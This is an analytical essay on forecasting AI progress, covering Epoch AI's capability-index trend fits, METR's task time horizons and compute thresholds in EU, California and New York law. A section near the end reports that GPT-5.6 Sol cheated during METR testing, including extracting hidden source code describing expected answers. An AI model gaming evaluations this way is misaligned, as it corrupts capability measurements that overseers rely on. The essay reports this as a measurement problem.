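The index also gives a rough idea of how much of a trend over time comes from training compute. Within three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe, Ho and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 units of capability, or 9 ECI points. Frontier models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods would have produced about 0.30 of that without any increase in compute. The plausible range for the 0.30 estimate is 0.1 to 0.5, so better methods could account for anywhere from less than a fifth of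 the yearly gain to most of it.

### Looking for a single bend

One way to test for acceleration is to fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Epoch AI did this with the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 breakpoint dates, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The ECI frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards.

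Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the two models using AIC and BIC, which penalise extra parameters. The two-line model scored better on both. The date of the change in slope was much less certain than the change itself, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

That interval ends before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The method may be unable to date the change correctly. Its two lines have to meet, so it can't represent a sudden jump. If scores jump and then rise faster, the best-fitting joined lines will tend to bend before the jump. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. If the reasoning line is extended backwards, it crosses the other in about February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models were released.

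Breakpoint tests can also detect accelerations that aren't there. Ho and colleagues created artificial data with no acceleration, and their detector still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. On the real data, it found that progress had become 1.95 times faster in 2024. This was just short of the twofold increase they required for a detection, so nearly identical evidence could have counted as an acceleration.

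### Eight curves in a forecasting contest

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test, asking which curve would have predicted later models best. It applied the test to four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time
- a mathematics index, built from individual questions in several benchmarks with a version of the item-response formula
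- a similar index for WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark on which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight candidates, where t is time and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data.

| Candidate | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for each class | A jump and a new slope are both possible |
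| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet | At most one bend |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | The rate of progress grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at time t₀ |

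Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, predicted the later ones and recorded the errors, then added the next observation and repeated the process until no data remained. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their root-mean-square error over the six months after the data used in each fit.

One step of this process can be reconstructed from the ECI scores Epoch AI published in September 2026. In a window from GPT-4 (March 2023) through GPT-5 (August 2025), 11 models set records. A single line through all 11 rises by 12.4 points a year, while a line through the six reasoning models among them rises by 14.0. Four more models set records in the next six months.

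| Model | ECI | Single line | Reasoning line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 150.3 | 150.2 | 152.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 153.1 | 151.6 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 155.1 | 152.4 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 156.2 | 154.3 | 157.3 |

The typical error is 1.8 points for the single line and 1.4 for the reasoning line. The reasoning line is more accurate, but one step like this would be only weak evidence that it is the better model.

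Epoch AI also prepared the data in four different ways and reached the same overall conclusions each time. One version used only record-setting models, and another included every main numbered release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best available score for each day, so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

### Two lines won on three measures

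Treating reasoning and non-reasoning models as separate classes gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

In Epoch AI's September 2026 follow-up, the ECI trend line for non-reasoning models rises by about 6 points a year and the line for reasoning models by about 14. When the first reasoning models came out, their line was 4.7 points higher, equal to almost nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

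The reasoning split combines tiers with curves by sorting models into two classes and fitting a trend to each. The classes differ in training method rather than release date, and developers released frontier models of both kinds between September 2024 and February 2025.

Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted them best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at tasks that allow few attempts and no tools. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change of slope.

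The three positive results are less independent than they look. All of them depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. The mathematics index also shares benchmarks with the ECI. Progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check, such as giving advice.

On each measure, the split did only slightly better than several of the accelerating curves, and dropping a single model or a short stretch of data could be enough to change the ranking. Epoch AI therefore doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate. The choice of curve matters much more for long forecasts than for the six-month test, because an exponential and a straight line can nearly coincide for half a year and be far apart after five years.

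It is also unclear exactly what separates the two classes. Developers began using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer at about the same time, so the data can't show how much each contributed. In its follow-up, Epoch AI classed every model up to and including GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, with seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, therefore counts as a reasoning model although it doesn't reason before answering. This doesn't affect the frontier line, because the model's score of 137.5 was well below the record, but a rule based on dates would be less reliable if developers went back to building frontier models without reasoning.

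A deeper problem is that the measured acceleration depends on the ECI's scale. A change of slope is meaningful only if a point gained at 150 represents as much progress as one gained at 130, and the ECI's equal intervals come from the sigmoid in its formula. Another reasonable formula could stretch the lower part of the scale and compress the upper part, which would reduce the acceleration. I would trust the jump to reasoning models more than the claim that progress became two to three times as fast, because stretching the scale cannot change the order in which models reached a given score. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and none of the models Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning has reached that score.

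### Why nobody could have fitted the second line in time

In early September 2024, there were no reasoning models yet, so separating them from other models would have given the same result as fitting a single line. On Epoch AI's current scores, five models, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had set records by then. A line through their scores rises by only 2.3 points a year and reaches 131 in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150.

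A line fitted to so few points is sensitive to each one, and this one depends heavily on GPT-4's early lead. Ho and colleagues made a similar forecast with an earlier set of scores and found that it would have underestimated the following year's progress only slightly. Their trend before 2024 was steeper, at about 8 ECI points a year. A forecaster at the time couldn't have calculated even the 6 points a year in Epoch AI's follow-up, because five of the ten models used to fit that line came out after o1-mini.

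The first reasoning models didn't settle the question either. By the end of 2024, o1-mini had set a record at 136.6 and o1 had set another at 142.7. The line through those two points rises by 23 points a year and predicts 157 for August 2025, which is seven points too high. By the time GPT-5 came out, there were six reasoning models to fit, and the slope had settled at about 14 points a year. The split therefore became useful for forecasting less than a year after the break, but only after the jump had happened.

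Cross-validation doesn't completely remove the benefit of hindsight. It hides later scores when fitting each curve, but Epoch AI chose the eight candidates in 2026, after reasoning models had proved important. Someone choosing candidates in mid-2024 might have included a curve with a bend, but would have had no reason to separate models into these two classes. To anticipate the jump, a forecaster would have needed evidence about its cause, such as a company's early internal results from reinforcement learning.

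### Whether the faster line has held

The later scores partly test the reasoning line. Epoch AI fitted the line to models released up to June 2026 and extended it to 3 September, which gave a predicted ECI of 165.3 (90% prediction interval 162.0 to 170.8). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing that day, scored 167. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives its score as 166, a difference small enough to come from refitting the index.

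Both scores are close to the forecast, but this was an easy test. The previous record in the fit, Claude Fable 5's 162.5, was already inside the interval, so a new model that only matched it would also have passed.

A longer forecast distinguishes the candidate trends more clearly. The reasoning line fitted only to models up to GPT-5 gives 165.4 for September 2026, almost 13 months after GPT-5, and is off by 1 or 2 points. The single line fitted over the same period gives 161.4 and is off by about 5. The older non-reasoning trend, extended from February 2025, would have reached only 145. These calculations use scores that Epoch AI revised after the later models came out, so they aren't quite the forecasts someone could have made in August 2025.

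From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the frontier rose by 16 or 17 points, a rate of about 15 to 16 points a year. GPT-5's score is fixed at 150 by definition, so all the uncertainty is in Astra's score. The rate is very close to the 15.5 points a year in Epoch AI's earlier breakpoint analysis and slightly above the 14 in its follow-up. The ECI shows no clear sign of a second acceleration by September 2026. A modest one could still be hidden, since an extra 2 points a year would add only about 2 points over this period, well within the normal scatter.

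The overall score also hides uneven progress. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the ECI but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by two points on the general ECI, but the two are tied on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, which combines different benchmarks. A high ECI also doesn't mean a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newer ones that then topped the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

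## Forecasting when AI will complete tasks of a given length

An ECI score ranks a model against others but doesn't show what work the model can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by how long tasks take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. METR plots time horizons against models' release dates, as Epoch AI does with ECI scores.

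### From timed tasks to a 50% horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from four file names, one of the shortest tasks, takes a person three seconds. Making a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

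The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals do each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. If there are no usable times, METR relies on an expert's estimate.
2. The AI model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at the level of human performance.
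3. METR fits a logistic curve, a type of sigmoid, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

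t = h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

On METR's original tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.58. The resulting curve predicts 96% success on one-minute tasks, 71% on one-hour tasks, 43% on eight-hour tasks and 22% on 40-hour tasks. The time horizon is a threshold that METR reads off this smooth curve, and at 90% reliability it would be about 7 minutes.

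The gap between 50% and 90% horizons can be far wider on some kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AIs will have 50% horizons of years to decades but 90% horizons of only hours or days on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

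### Three fitting windows, three forecasts

Kwa and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that horizons doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and reported that horizons had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023 and every 88.6 days since 2024. The figure since 2019 still uses the old suite's results for models from before 2023.

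If horizons double every D days, a horizon of h grows to h·2^(n/D) after n days. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on the enlarged suite, the three rates give horizons of 19, 37 and 93 hours after one year, and 70, 255 and about 1,600 hours after two. The fastest forecast is five times the slowest after one year and 23 times after two.

Fitting the trend only to recent models suits a forecaster who thinks the rate of progress has changed, as Epoch AI's comparison of one trend line with two classes of model suggests. But this fit uses fewer models and is more sensitive to the choice of tasks. Enlarging the task suite, without changing the models, cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. It lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

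### What later measurements showed

Two later models give an early check on the three forecasts. The projections below start from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes.

| Model | 2019 trend | 2023 trend | 2024 trend | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 6.9 hours | 7.9 hours | 9.4 hours | 12.0 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 8.6 hours | 10.8 hours | 15.2 hours | at least 16 hours |

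Both estimates are above the fastest projection. The 12-hour figure includes a correction from March 2026, when METR (2026) removed a mistaken penalty that had made the success curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The 320-minute starting point predates the correction, so correcting it would lower the projections slightly.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee writes that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that their own month-old forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

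However, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which includes all three projections. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) therefore leaves open whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview can't resolve the question.

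The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, none takes more than 30 hours, and METR had human completion times for just five of those 31. *How to game the METR plot* points out that there were also only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where the time horizons of the best 2025 models fell. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduces the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removes its high scores on a few research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

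The shape of the curve also affects the estimated horizons. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The curve has only one slope, so occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten it everywhere, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

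Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They fitted a flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. Extending an AI model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a standard logistic fit, mainly for AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

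Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's general ability and rescaled it, the result almost matched METR's chart, so the chart may track ability well even where its labels in minutes are misleading. They also see no reason to assume difficulty will keep rising at the same rate for tasks much longer than today's.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful.

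### The case for a curve that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the same data support a plateau about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 record-setting models released up to November 2025. Growth on the fitted curve was fastest on 6 June 2025 and slowed after that. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

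This comparison favours the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise squared errors in minutes, while METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm. Squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the newest models. A 20% error on a three-hour horizon adds about 1,300 to the total, but a tenfold error on GPT-2's two-second horizon adds less than 0.1. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable and that they tested the fit only on the data used to make it.

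The simple sigmoid also implies a ceiling, which models soon passed. A sigmoid that starts at zero levels off at twice its value at the steepest point. On METR's original tasks, o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 94 minutes and Grok 4 (July 2025) had a horizon of 109 minutes, so the ceiling would be somewhere near 200 minutes. Opus 4.5, which Ge and colleagues did not include, scored 289 minutes on the same tasks, although its interval was very wide. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is well beyond the ceiling, even allowing for the switch to a newer task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

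Their second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for a base model's ability and one for reasoning:

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

Here d is the release date, b and r are the sigmoids, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For models without reasoning, r is zero. In the fit, base ability grows fastest in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. Ge and colleagues proved, for a simplified version, that a product of staggered sigmoids can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one passes its steepest point. A straight line on METR's chart could therefore continue until shortly before a plateau, unless another breakthrough arrived.

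METR generally answers proposals of a logistic trend by saying that it has seen no sign of exponential growth slowing, and that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential and reveals little about the ceiling. That is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but it also means that past exponential growth can't rule out a ceiling. The ECI showed no slowdown by September 2026. This counts against a plateau soon after June, but it covers only a few months. Ge and colleagues themselves call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts are.

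### Linking the horizon to compute

Kwa and colleagues note that the horizon trend may slow if growth in training compute slows, though better algorithms could partly offset this. A trend over release dates can't measure the effect of slower compute growth, because it doesn't separate compute from other causes.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models AI progress in terms of effective compute and assumes that each tenfold increase adds a fixed number of ECI points. In August 2026, it estimated that the frontier was gaining 15 ECI points a year. If horizons double every four months, they double once for every five points. Ho and colleagues estimated that Llama models gained about 9 points per tenfold increase in training compute, which would make horizons about 3.5 times longer. This conversion is rough because those Llama models came before reasoning training and the relationship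 between the ECI and the horizon may change. The AI Futures Project says that people strongly disagree about whether each further increase in effective compute will produce more doublings than the last.

### Turning a milestone into a date

To forecast a date, someone first has to choose the horizon that would count as the milestone. With a constant doubling time D, the wait from a current horizon h to a required horizon H is

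D·log₂(H/h)

Kwa and colleagues chose one working month, or 167 hours, as a milestone. Their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029, or about 2027 if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued. The dates below for a 50% horizon start from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and use the three doubling times from January 2026.

| Required horizon | 2019 trend | 2023 trend | 2024 trend |
|---|---|---|---|
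| Working week (40 hours) | June 2027 | December 2026 | August 2026 |
| Working month (167 hours) | July 2028 | September 2027 | February 2027 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | July 2030 | December 2028 | December 2027 |

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) makes similar projections and gives each a range by repeatedly resampling the models. These ranges leave out the uncertainty in METR's tasks. The paper describes its dates as extrapolations, not forecasts of when AI will replace software products.

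If the horizon doubles at a constant rate, misjudging the required horizon by a given factor shifts the forecast date by a fixed amount. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary for an "automated coder" from three years to one. An AI system reaches this milestone when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. If the horizon doubles every four months, the cut brings the date forward by 4 × log₂ 3 months, or about six months. Changing the required success rate can matter more. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was almost 11 times its 80% horizon, and at the same doubling rate the 80% horizon would take nearly 14 months to grow that much.

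The further away the milestone is, the more an error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of roughly one hour, about 12.5 doublings short of three working years. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Over 12.5 doublings, that brings the forecast forward by almost 19 months, three times as much as the lower requirement does.

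AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. If the time horizon started at one hour and doubled steadily every four months, it would reach one working year in about October 2029. Kokotajlo's date is earlier because the group's model allows progress to speed up, for example as AI does more of the research.

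By August, the group considered the time horizon a weak basis for this forecast because it was unclear which horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite one did. The group added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would require an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, giving a forecast of May 2028.

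Using uplift makes the forecast depend less on the choice of milestone and more on the starting point. Requiring an uplift of 32 instead of 20 adds only three and a half months. Current uplift is much less certain, though. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. The wait is 44 months starting from the first value and 13 months from the second. All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found encouraging, but it acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced its choice of parameters.

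Even a correct forecast of METR's horizon may not predict when AI will do the same amount of ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared extrapolations of METR's horizon with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. He found that the 80% horizon on these tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. The comparison covers only four months, but it tests whether forecasts based on benchmark tasks hold for real jobs, which a better fit to METR's data can't do.

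### GPT-5.6 Sol's three horizons

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a horizon can depend on the scoring rule. When METR (2026) tested it in June 2026, it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
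|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the first figure is close to Opus 4.6's. The last is about 24 times higher, an increase that would take more than 18 months at a rate of one doubling every four months.

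None of these ways of handling cheating solves the problem. A model that cheats might have been able to complete the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR without any data on several of its most informative long tasks.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. Because that judgement relies on the trend, a forecaster can't use it as independent evidence that the trend has continued.

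## Legal thresholds at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

A developer can calculate training compute before training a model, and lawmakers have used it to pick out the models that need closer attention. The EU put its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York chose 10^26. A law based only on capability tests could not classify a model until it had been trained. METR, for example, could test GPT-5.6 Sol only after OpenAI had trained it, and even then METR's three estimates of the model's time horizon were far apart.

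### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides general-purpose models into two tiers. Developers in both tiers must document their models, follow copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models in the lower tier. Developers of models in the upper tier, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyber attack.

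A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities". According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, these are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the rule on the Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

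A developer can contest that presumption. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model stays in the upper tier. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, but it then has to make the case itself, taking into account such things as the model's number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use.

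The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus amendments, still sets it at 10^25 FLOP. It is less clear whether the Commission has designated any model as having systemic risk. Article 52 requires it to publish and update a list of such models, but the Commission's page on the article links only to its guidelines.

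The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and allows exceptions above and below the threshold. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP does not count if transcribing speech is all it can do well.

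The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data, about 17 trillion tokens by the formula C ≈ 6ND. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the draft set the threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it because the smaller models among its draft examples came from academics and non-profits doing research, and it considered these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. The change moved language models between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP from above the threshold to below it.

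### Models that another company modifies

A company that trains someone else's model further may become legally responsible for the result, but not every modification creates a new model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the guidelines' test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. On a logarithmic axis, increasing a model's training compute by a third moves it only an eighth of the distance between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

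The one-third rule also creates artefacts. Suppose four companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they receive. The last model has 2.9 times the compute of the first, but no company exceeds the one-third threshold if each compares its work only with the model it received.

A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a fallback figure. For an original model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a third of that is fifty times the fallback. A company that has to use the fallback could therefore be responsible for a modification when a company that knows the original's compute would not be.

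### California and New York

The 10^26 threshold first appeared in a US executive order of October 2023, which required developers to notify the federal government about models above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but states have since adopted the number. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

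California adds a revenue test. Every frontier developer has some duties, such as publishing information about a new model, but the heaviest apply only to companies that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Those companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

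The revenue test spares small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of what a company can afford to train. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a model well above 10^26 FLOP and still avoid the heaviest duties. Its duties would increase when its sales passed $500 million, even if it had not changed the model.

### Why regulators use compute

Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a first filter. It can be measured before training, tends to rise with capability, and is roughly proportional to its cost. A high compute threshold therefore exempts most small developers even without a revenue test. Outsiders such as cloud providers can also check how much compute a developer used without learning details of the model.

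They want the filter to let regulators see which models might cause large-scale harm and to make companies put enough resources into understanding those risks. They would also allow precautionary safety measures above the threshold, provided that developers can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. A developer whose model is wrongly flagged would then have to run an unnecessary evaluation, which is much less serious than a permanent restriction. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is harder to correct, because nobody may look at it closely.

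Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, suggest that developers report two separate estimates of training compute, one based on the hardware and its running time and the other on the model's parameters and data. A large disagreement between the two would be a warning sign, as would a model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. But external checking is harder in practice, because regulators don't clearly have the legal power to demand data from cloud providers, and a developer could still hide a whole training run.

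### Hooker's objection

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will soon be outdated. She pointed to small recent models that outperform much larger older ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which beats Falcon 180B. Her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* extends the argument to research, where she sees extra training compute as a less and less reliable way to improve performance.

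The two models in the Falcon example differ less in compute than in parameters. Llama 3 8B has about a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, against Falcon's 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND formula, Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24, about five times as much. Compute is therefore a better guide to capability than size here, though ranking by compute still puts the two models in the wrong order.

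Heim and Koessler agree that Hooker raises relevant problems, but they think she overlooks the purpose of a first filter and misdescribes some existing rules. They expect algorithms to improve gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust the threshold.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. At those rates, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in 1.4 to 3.9 years. The slower rate leaves time for a normal legislative review, but the faster one leaves very little, and the EU did not change its threshold in the Act's first two years. Erben and colleagues also concede that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, and that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. Hooker's objection is strong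 against a threshold that nobody updates, but weaker against using compute to decide whom to ask for more information.

### Models close to the line

Outsiders have to estimate how much compute a model took, and they may not be able to tell whether it is above 10^25 FLOP even if they know the exact number of chips and the training dates. One A100 chip, running at its full speed of 312 trillion operations a second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Real training runs use only part of that speed, between 20% and 60% in Epoch AI's data, so 10,000 A100s running for 13 weeks could perform between 4.9 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

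Suppose an estimate C has a typical error of a factor s, and the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic axis. The probability that the true value lies above a threshold T is then

P = Φ(log(C/T) / log s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For an estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a factor of two, log(0.8)/log(2) is −0.32, which gives 37%.

| Estimated compute (FLOP) | Chance that the true value is above 10^25 |
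|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10^24 | 2% |
| 5 × 10^24 | 16% |
| 8 × 10^24 | 37% |
| 10^25 | 50% |
| 2 × 10^25 | 84% |
| 4 × 10^25 | 98% |

If the typical error were only 20%, the chance that the model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP is above 10^25 would fall to 11%. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's compute is much less precise, with a tenfold range. If that range is a 90% interval, the typical error is almost a factor of two, and GPT-5, one of the most capable models of 2025, has about a 28% chance of being above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

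These errors matter less for a count of models than for any single one. If 15 models are spread evenly across each tenfold step in compute, an outsider with this typical error will wrongly put about two models below the line and about two above it. The total will be nearly right, but the list of models above the line will include some wrong ones and miss others.

### Staying under the line

A fixed legal threshold gives developers a reason to stop just below it. Heim and Koessler consider compute thresholds hard to circumvent because using less compute makes a model less capable. This is convincing for large cuts but much less so for small ones. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could get under the EU's threshold by cutting compute by a sixth. At the 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute that Ho and colleagues found for Llama models, this would lower the model's score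 by 0.7 points, equivalent to less than three weeks of progress at the recent rate for frontier models.

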